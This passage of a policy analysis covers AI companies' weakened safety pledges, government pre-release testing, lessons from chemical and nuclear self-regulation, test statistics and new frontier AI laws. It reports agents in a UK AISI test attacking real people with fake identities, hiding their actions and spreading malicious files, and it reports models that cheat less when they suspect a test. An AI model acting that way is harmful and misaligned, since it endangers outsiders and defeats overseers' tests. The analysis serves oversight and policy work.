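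Google DeepMind made one of its thresholds vaguer. Previously, a model would cross it if it sped up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new version drops the figure and compares the model with "historical rates", which makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how common such changes are. Zhu collected every public version of the 12 frameworks and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. About 75 per cent of the existing commitments that changed in substance became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That percentage excludes the 173 new commitments the companies added. If additions count as improvements, slightly under half of all the changes were for the worse.

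For 64 per cent of the changes companies made to their commitments, their own accounts of the revisions did not identify the particular commitment and how it had changed. The figure falls to 30 per cent if naming the general subject is counted as enough. By the stricter standard, companies failed to identify 70 per cent of the commitments they weakened, compared with 52 per cent of those they strengthened.

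OpenAI's first safety framework committed it to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a clause on outside evaluation that OpenAI could use at its discretion, and its list of 12 changes did not mention this. OpenAI has since given CAISI and UK AISI a good deal of access, so the weaker wording did not mean less testing. But if OpenAI stopped giving access, critics would have a weaker written commitment to point to.

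An obvious weakness of Zhu's method is that Claude models helped with the first round of coding and then checked it, and no human other than Zhu did any checks. Anthropic makes Claude, and Anthropic's policy accounts for about a third of the changes. The results held up when Zhu used different Claude models, though their codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change.

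The most important change was to companies' pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped these pledges. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic changed its pledge in February 2026, arguing that it made little sense to bind itself alone.

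That may be a good argument, but at Seoul all four companies had committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for a company whose rivals went ahead. A policy that adds such an exception is hard to reconcile with that commitment, even if none of the four has yet released a model in those circumstances.

The index is also the most recent broad comparison of the companies. Seven reviewers graded nine of them in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute could not verify what companies said about themselves, and reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute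 has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. However, the evidence that companies changed their pause pledges comes from their own documents and does not depend on the reviewers' grades.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised at Seoul. Meta and Nvidia have also released open-weight models, and both have published frameworks.

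### Early access for British testers

The first public dispute over a promise of access came in April 2024, when Politico reported that UK AISI was unable to test most leading models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not provided the access that Rishi Sunak had described five months earlier as part of a "landmark agreement". Google DeepMind seemed to be a partial exception.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very hard to do. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

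Meta had the better defence, because it had only endorsed the loosely worded Bletchley statement. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised Britain "early or priority access" in June 2023, but gave no date or list of models. A company could keep that promise by letting UK AISI study a model that was already on sale. So it is hard to say either company broke its promise, but Sunak had given the public good reason to expect more.

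Clark's point about practical difficulty was reasonable at the time, because UK AISI was less than six months old and nobody had settled how to give a government secure access to an unfinished model. The difficulty proved manageable. In June 2024 Anthropic let UK AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch, and by 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI were working closely with the institute.

Access therefore improved greatly without any change in the law, as supporters of voluntary agreements would have predicted. But the companies could still reverse the improvement without breaking any published commitment, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

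### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Under the White House commitments, companies had agreed to publish reports on all significant new models, including the results of safety evaluations. At Seoul they had also promised to be open about how they were carrying out their frameworks.

Google responded that the model was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the company wanted to release the model in a limited way, collect feedback and publish a model card when it became generally available. Doshi said Google had already done safety testing, including red-teaming.

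By then, however, anyone with a Google account could use the model for free. If a company can release a model to the public, call it experimental and postpone the report, the report comes too late to help the model's first users. But neither promise set a deadline or defined "release", so Google could argue that it was keeping both.

Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after it launched Gemini 2.5. Outside experts complained that the card contained little detail and did not mention the company's own Frontier Safety Framework. A fuller version followed at the end of April. In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was honouring the commitments and that UK AISI and other outsiders had tested the model.

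OpenAI also relied on a definition when it released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Its argument was more defensible than Google's, since OpenAI already had stronger models on the market, but here too the company decided for itself whether its promise applied.

Google's practice later improved, perhaps partly because of the criticism. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report on the tests under its safety framework, and said it had given UK AISI early access. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, so not everything companies have published since then can be credited to voluntary promises.

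### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Other industries offer better evidence on whether promises change behaviour, because companies that joined a voluntary programme can be compared with companies that stayed out. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. American chemical companies feared strict new laws, and in 1988 their main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. They reported their own progress to the association, which did not then require outside audits.

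Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of factories' yearly releases of certain chemicals, which a 1986 law made them report. For 1987 to 1996, they calculated whether each company polluted more or less than expected for the size and industry of its plants, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They then compared members of the association with non-members.

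Members polluted more than comparable companies, and joining did not make them improve any faster. Some estimates suggested they improved more slowly. Pollution was falling across the industry, so anyone who looked only at members would have thought the programme was working. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can enjoy the reputation of a programme without doing the work. They reported that the association had not expelled any company for failing to comply.

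Later research on pollution had similar results. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership increased a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

In a companion study of accidents, however, the same two economists found that Responsible Care made accidents about 69 per cent less likely. The difference may arise because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours, who may never notice it. If so, AI companies should be more reliable about fixing flaws that would embarrass them or hurt their customers than about reducing risks to strangers. OpenAI's one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent and its slow warning to Australia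 fit this pattern, though two incidents are weak evidence.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to voluntarily cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. It aimed to reduce releases from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by the end of 1992 and by 50 per cent by the end of 1995. Nearly 1,300 companies joined, and total releases had halved by 1994, a year early.

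The programme deserves only part of the credit for the cuts. It measured them from a baseline three years before it began, so its total included cuts that companies had already made, as well as cuts by companies that never joined. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) tried to isolate the programme's effect by comparing chemical companies that joined with those that did not, allowing for differences between the two groups. They found that taking part did reduce releases between 1991 and 1993.

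Gamper-Rabindran (2006) then removed from the data two chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because the law already required companies to phase them out. Without those two, the programme no longer seemed to have reduced emissions in several of the industries studied. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) also concluded that most of the fall in emissions continued an earlier trend.

Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam (2008) found a real reduction in pollution, but attributed part of it to the EPA's other powers. Companies that joined the voluntary program later received fewer inspections, and the prospect of gentler treatment seems to have encouraged them to join. A regulator can only offer that reward if it has the power to inspect.

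It is similarly hard to tell how much the commitments made at Seoul changed what AI companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute notes that they did so as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached. Some of this work would probably have happened without the Seoul commitments.

### The nuclear operators' institute

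The strongest example of self-regulation is in nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. INPO sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies, who know where to look for problems. INPO then grades the plant, and for many years its president announced the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

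Joseph Rees studied INPO for his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry, so each had a strong interest in how the others behaved. Rees relied on documents and interviews with people in the industry and concluded that INPO had made plants considerably safer. American reactors also became more reliable, with output rising from about 56 per cent of their maximum in 1980 to about 90 per cent by 2002.

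This is weaker evidence than the studies of chemical plants. Rees had no non-members for comparison because every operator belonged to INPO, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules over the same period. Output is also only a rough guide to safety.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO depended heavily on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the operating company's directors a severe letter about its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Pressure from other operators seems to have worked much better once the government had shown that it would close a plant.

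Even the two together could miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had built up over several years of inspections.

### What AI has in common with these programmes

The programmes differed in several ways that might explain their results:

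| | Responsible Care, 1988–2001 | 33/50 | INPO | AI testing agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Codes of practice | Fixed cuts by fixed dates | Detailed standards, with grades | Mostly general; the September accord had no dates until the White House published a timetable in December 2026 |
| **Measurement** | Public pollution data, required by law | Public pollution data, required by law | Inspections by INPO and the regulator | Government tests, where companies allow them |
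| **Cost of falling short** | Little | Bad publicity, possibly more inspections | Pressure from other operators, higher premiums | Bad publicity, possible loss of official goodwill |
| **Power to stop the activity** | No part of the programme | No part of the programme | Regulator can shut a plant | No general power to block a release |
| **Result** | More pollution, fewer accidents | Disputed | Probably safer plants | Improved access, weaker pledges to pause |

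Three programmes are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. Good public data was evidently not enough, since Responsible Care's members did no better than other companies even though economists could measure their pollution. A precise goal probably helped the 33/50 programme, because each company and its critics could tell whether it was on course. INPO did best, but its system was more demanding, since expert inspectors visited every plant and a regulator could close one.

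The AI industry already has some of this. It has only a few leading developers, fewer than the companies that founded INPO. CAISI and UK AISI have skilled testers who can find problems a company has missed, much as INPO's teams do. The September accord set no deadlines, but the timetable the White House published for it on 3 December 2026 is precise enough for an outsider to check whether each company has hired its auditor.

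AI has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, so nobody can compare all the companies from year to year on the same legally required data. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AI companies' voluntary commitments as failing four of six tests of good governance, and criticizes the companies for defining the risks and choosing the criteria themselves. Nuclear operators also wrote their own standards, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, so standards written by an industry do not necessarily fail. But nuclear operators could not skip inspections, and their regulator had its own inspectors at every plant.

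AI companies also have less reason to help one another than American electricity companies did in the 1980s. Most of those companies had a local monopoly, so they could share their methods without losing customers to one another. If OpenAI has an accident, some of its customers may move to Anthropic or Google. A disaster large enough to bring strict laws on the whole industry would hurt all of them, and fear of that may be one reason six rivals signed the September accord together. But they have not agreed to inspect one another, and competition would make inspections difficult because a visiting engineer from a rival would learn much more than whether the safeguards worked.

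The US government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, so it can sometimes act as the nuclear regulator did at Peach Bottom. But Anthropic had not violated any published standard. Nuclear operators knew which rules could get a plant closed, so they had a reason to listen when INPO told them they were close to breaking one.

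## Whether the tests reveal the risks that matter

A company can keep all its promises about testing and still release a dangerous model, because the tests may miss the danger. Government testers have found serious problems, such as the flaws in ChatGPT Agent and the simulated supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra, but their results are harder to interpret when they find nothing.

### What a clean result means

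Suppose testers run a model n times and it never does anything dangerous. If the runs are independent and the model fails in a fraction p of them, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a model fails at rate p, the chance that n independent tests find no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance is 0.05 when np is about 3, so if n tests find no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

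If a model completes 300 test runs without failing, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1 per cent. A model that failed 1 per cent of the time would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but 300 runs are too few to show it.

Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million clean runs. That may be affordable when each run is a short question that a program can score, but it is much less realistic for agents. The fastest successful run on UK AISI's Zero Energy range used about $50 of computing, and 3 million runs at that price would cost $150 million.

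The runs also have to be independent, and often they aren't. If testers write ten scenarios and run each one 30 times, they have 300 runs but only ten situations. When a model's behaviour depends mostly on the situation, this is closer to ten runs' worth of evidence than 300. Ten clean situations are compatible with a model that fails in about 26 per cent of them. (The shortcut gives 30 per cent, because it slightly overstates the limit when n is small.)

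Even a well-founded limit applies only to conditions like those of the test. After release, users give a model longer documents, vaguer instructions and different tools than testers do, and developers build new products on it. Thousands of copies may also work at once and affect one another, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board before the Hugging Face attack. A test that runs one agent at a time would not show these effects.

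Attackers are a worse problem for the calculation because it assumes that real requests resemble a random sample of the test requests. An attacker keeps trying requests until one works, then reuses or sells it. A safeguard that fails on one request in a million could therefore fail nearly every time for someone who has found the right wording.

Showing that a model has a dangerous ability takes much less evidence than showing that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-defended network once, without cheating, it has the ability to do so, however many other attempts fail. A government can therefore put more trust in a test that finds a dangerous ability than in one that doesn't. The rate at which a model misbehaves in scenarios that tempt it to, like those UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra, can still overstate the danger.

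### What testers do not get to see

Some clean results mean little because the testers had too little time. Charnock and colleagues noted in their January 2026 paper on external access that UK AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers need time to design tests for a particular model, fix those that don't work and repeat those with puzzling results.

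More time also allows more runs, but the benefit is limited. Suppose each run of an agent takes five hours and testers can manage 20 at once. Working round the clock, they could complete 480 runs in five days. If no run showed a problem, the upper limit on the problem's rate would be about 0.6 per cent. Twenty days of such runs would lower it to about 0.16 per cent. The extra days would probably be more useful for inventing new scenarios.

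Testers may also get a different version of the model than the public does. A company can change its safeguards after the tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, or train the model further. Testing the public version later does not fully solve this problem, partly because usage limits can prevent testers from completing enough runs. If the company keeps replacing the model, other researchers can't repeat the test.

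Outside testers know least about what happens inside the company. They usually test a model by sending it requests over the internet, which doesn't let them check whether anyone reads the company's security alerts or what the company's own agents can access. Faults of this kind led to the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face attack.

Under the August framework, companies reportedly submit models close to launch, which leaves dangers that arise earlier unexamined. UK AISI wrote in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

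A company can also withhold a model from testers altogether. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic let similar American organisations test the model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, which limited how many people could misuse it, but their version had relaxed safeguards. UK AISI's access seems to have resumed soon afterwards, because it tested the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, before release.

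### Proposals for deeper access

In January, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, matched to how much is at stake:

- **Black-box access with minimal information** might be enough for a small update or a model that poses little risk.
- **Grey-box access with substantial information** would suit a model with a significant jump in abilities.
- **White-box access with comprehensive information** would suit a much larger jump, or a case where the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

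Deeper access would help testers find abilities that ordinary questions miss. It could also correct false alarms, so a company might sometimes benefit.

The main drawback for the company would be the risk of leaks. Even grey-box access can expose secrets, because a tester may be able to work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. Someone who has studied a company's filters closely knows how to get round them. An evaluator who works for several developers might also carry ideas from one to another without meaning to. The company's staff would have to set up protections against these risks, and a longer evaluation could delay a launch.

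Charnock and colleagues think the benefits might outweigh these drawbacks, partly because companies already volunteer for outside evaluations. Volunteering shows that companies find limited access worthwhile, but it is weaker evidence that they would find it worthwhile to let outsiders inspect or retrain a model. Some of the technical protections also aren't ready. Secure enclaves, which let people run calculations on data they can't see, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

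A second paper, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026), recommends giving independent evaluators much the same access to a company's systems, staff and documents as an employee doing similar work. The evaluators would usually work in the company's offices, as government inspectors do in nuclear power and banking. At a minimum, they would check how the company monitors its own AI agents, what it prevents those agents from doing, and whether its models behave as intended throughout development.

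In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several weaknesses the company did not know about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to read that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

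These were small trials, and Charnock and colleagues propose a more permanent arrangement. Evaluators would be at the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details from a report but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluators would tell readers if a removal affected the conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond to the report. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to the government if that failed.

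This would burden a company more than the January proposal would. Evaluators in the building might overhear plans unrelated to their work, so the company would have to vet them, supervise them and perhaps bar them from joining a competitor for a while. Engineers would spend time answering questions instead of building products. The evaluators might also find misconduct that led to lawsuits. For a company spending billions on computing, losing control over bad news is probably a bigger deterrent than the staff time.

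The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which it said carried out its commitments under the September accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give evaluators employee-level access.

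### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access to a company's building is less useful if the staff are afraid to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". All three had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

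OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe the information or what the researchers had done with it.

The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in online posts. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports Korbak's account of being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, the evaluator. Korbak replied that "talking to METR" was the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's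 near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality policy while trying to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly when the disclosure embarrasses it. Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI treated them fairly.

The dismissals will probably make OpenAI's staff less candid with outside assessors. They could not have changed METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which was published earlier, in late August. But five weeks after announcing the dismissals, OpenAI signed up four assessors, including METR. An engineer who meets METR's staff now has a reason to check with a lawyer before mentioning a problem nobody has asked about. The three dismissed researchers said they feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

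Employees' uncertainty about what they may tell evaluators weakens the argument that voluntary testing makes companies more candid. Even if a company wants to be open, an employee has to guess how much to say, and could lose their job by guessing wrong. Charnock and colleagues recommend settling access rights, information handling and legal protections before an assessment begins. A written list of what staff may tell evaluators would have protected both OpenAI's secrets and its researchers.

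### When a test causes harm

On 28 July 2026 UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. Staff stopped every run of the evaluation within about an hour, but the agents' unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

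Most of the actions came from one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It researched the open-source project's maintainers, then used several invented identities to press one of them to approve its code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to get strangers, or their AI coding tools, to run files it sent them. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

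The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. In several cases, only a person's alertness had prevented harm.

UK AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so the agents had not broken out of anything. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before. A mistake in some prompts also led agents to believe they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. This explains part of the behaviour, but some agents attacked outsiders even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

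No agent running on the other five models took unauthorised action, but UK AISI ran those models only 44 times in total, or about nine times each. Nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 28 per cent, which is higher than the 21 per cent observed for Mythos 5. So the test was good evidence against Mythos 5 but very weak evidence that the other models were safer.

The incident also led UK AISI to pause its riskiest cyber evaluations, and the institute resumed most of its work only around the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause. By the time testing resumed, the institute had tightened internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran and changed how it designed them.

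Companies have had similar accidents and sometimes failed to notice them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which Claude had got into other people's systems. That search was quick and missed a set of records. Anthropic found a fourth case only in August, after coming across those records while gathering material to share with METR for outside scrutiny. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

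Testers can avoid such accidents by simulating the outside world, as UK AISI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra for supply-chain attacks. This protects real software maintainers, but a model may detect that the people it is dealing with are simulated.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It matters because the model might then behave better than it would in ordinary use.

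UK AISI published new evidence in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96 per cent of runs. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

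The 96 per cent figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 was sure it was in a test, or that it changed its behaviour in 96 per cent of runs. It also does not measure how well the model can tell a test from real work. If the model wondered about being tested almost as often when helping a real accountant, the suspicion would give it little reason to treat the two differently. UK AISI has separate evidence from an earlier study of Claude models, all of which could reliably distinguish its test scenarios from records of real use when asked.

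Anthropic has tried to measure whether Mythos 5.2 acts differently when it suspects it is being tested. It used tools that examine the model's internal workings, so it did not have to rely on what the model wrote. In 43 per cent of the automated tests, the readings linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

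A small experiment on Fable 5.2, a related model, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

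The research took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Telling a model that it is being tested is also different from letting it guess. But if suspecting a test has a similar effect to being told about one, a model that cheats 7 per cent of the time in testing could cheat about five times as often when it thinks the work is real.

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave after release if the model suspects it is being tested. Tests for dangerous abilities are less affected, because a model that completes a difficult attack has the ability whether or not it suspects a test. However, a model might hide an ability by failing on purpose.

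*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model mentions a simulation. UK AISI's researchers recreated the July incident in simulations to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were poor. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its stated belief that the targets were simulated therefore cannot fully excuse the attacks.

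Newer models did better, but it is unclear why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree over whether improved training or awareness of the test was responsible. The answer matters for deciding whether to trust the newer models, but it can't be determined from the attack rates alone.

Testers can make their scenarios harder to recognise as tests. UK AISI built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of being tested much less often there than in the standard version of Petri. Disguising tests may become harder as models improve. The most realistic test would use the real internet, which is how the July incident happened.

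### What laws could fix and what needs better science

Some of these limits exist only because companies decide what to share, but others would remain even if a government had every power it asked for.

| Limit | What a legal power could do | What science still has to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Set a minimum period for testing | Which tests to run in that time |
| The public gets a different version | Require the final version and notice of later changes | Which changes are large enough to need new tests |
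| Internal use stays hidden | Let inspectors see systems, records and staff | How to find one bad run among billions |
| Staff fear speaking to evaluators | Protect honest disclosures to them | Little |
| Rare failures | Make companies pay for more runs | How to find failures without millions of runs |
| Evaluation awareness | Require white-box access | How to tell what a model would do if it didn't suspect a test |
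| Tests that harm outsiders | Require safe isolation and prompt reporting | How to make a simulation convincing |

The first four are mostly about access, so advocates of binding rules have a good case there. A law could have given UK AISI more than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But in October UK AISI said it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers and preferred to work with them on best practice that could later inform technical standards.

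The last three support the view that testing is too immature to be the only basis for judging whether a model is safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that evaluation before release is still necessary but that control should depend more on gradual release, live monitoring and handling incidents well.

Outside researchers would have a better chance of understanding evaluation awareness if they could study a model's internal workings. But Anthropic already has complete access to Mythos 5.2, and according to cheema, the company still has not shown how much this awareness affects the model's behavior.

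## What laws add to voluntary agreements

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law on frontier AI, and two of the three were in force by December 2026. These laws require companies to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and avoid misleading claims about risk. None requires companies to give government testers a new model before release, which is the main thing CAISI and UK AISI get from voluntary agreements. Several bills in Congress would require this, but none had become law.

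### The European Union's AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. Developers have to document how they built a model, give information about it to companies that build products on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is placed in this category unless its developer can show that it doesn't belong there, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add other models.

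A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold, which may be months before launch. It must then test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer runs the tests itself or hires someone else to run them, so the Commission learns about the model early but does not get to try it.

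A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission by other means that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

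Companies that follow the safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each new model that explains why they consider its risks acceptable. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, so officials may first read about a model's dangers on the day it is released. Companies must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They have between two and 15 days to make a first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm.

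The Commission's own powers matter mostly after release. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California and New York

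California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies have to:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days
- publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, with a summary of their risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played
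- send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from internal deployment, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the company's duties, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in less than 18 hours. The EU's maximum fine for a company with sales of $100 billion would be $3 billion.

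The duty to follow a published framework is probably the biggest change from the voluntary system. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The group argued that because OpenAI had treated the model as High risk for cybersecurity, its framework required extra safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that it had followed its framework, because those safeguards were meant for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Such a dispute would have been about OpenAI's reputation before 2026, but the attorney general could now ask a court to decide what the framework means.

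Companies may respond by promising less. SB 53 does not set a level of risk that a framework has to rule out, so a company can protect itself by writing "may" where it used to write "will". The 30-day rule would have required companies to disclose many of the unannounced changes that Zhu found in safety frameworks, but not to reverse them.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature had passed a stronger bill, which would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the text close to that of California's law. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, shorter than California's, and gave oversight to a new office in its financial regulator. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation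 and $3 million for later ones.

### Disclosure without access

| | CAISI agreements | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Five developers that signed | Developers of models above 10²⁵ calculations, or that the Commission designates | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Much as in California |
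| **Main duties** | Only what the company has agreed to | Test, reduce risks, report to the Commission | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report on each model | Much as in California |
| **Government testing before release** | Yes | No routine right | No | No |
| **Incident reports** | None announced | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
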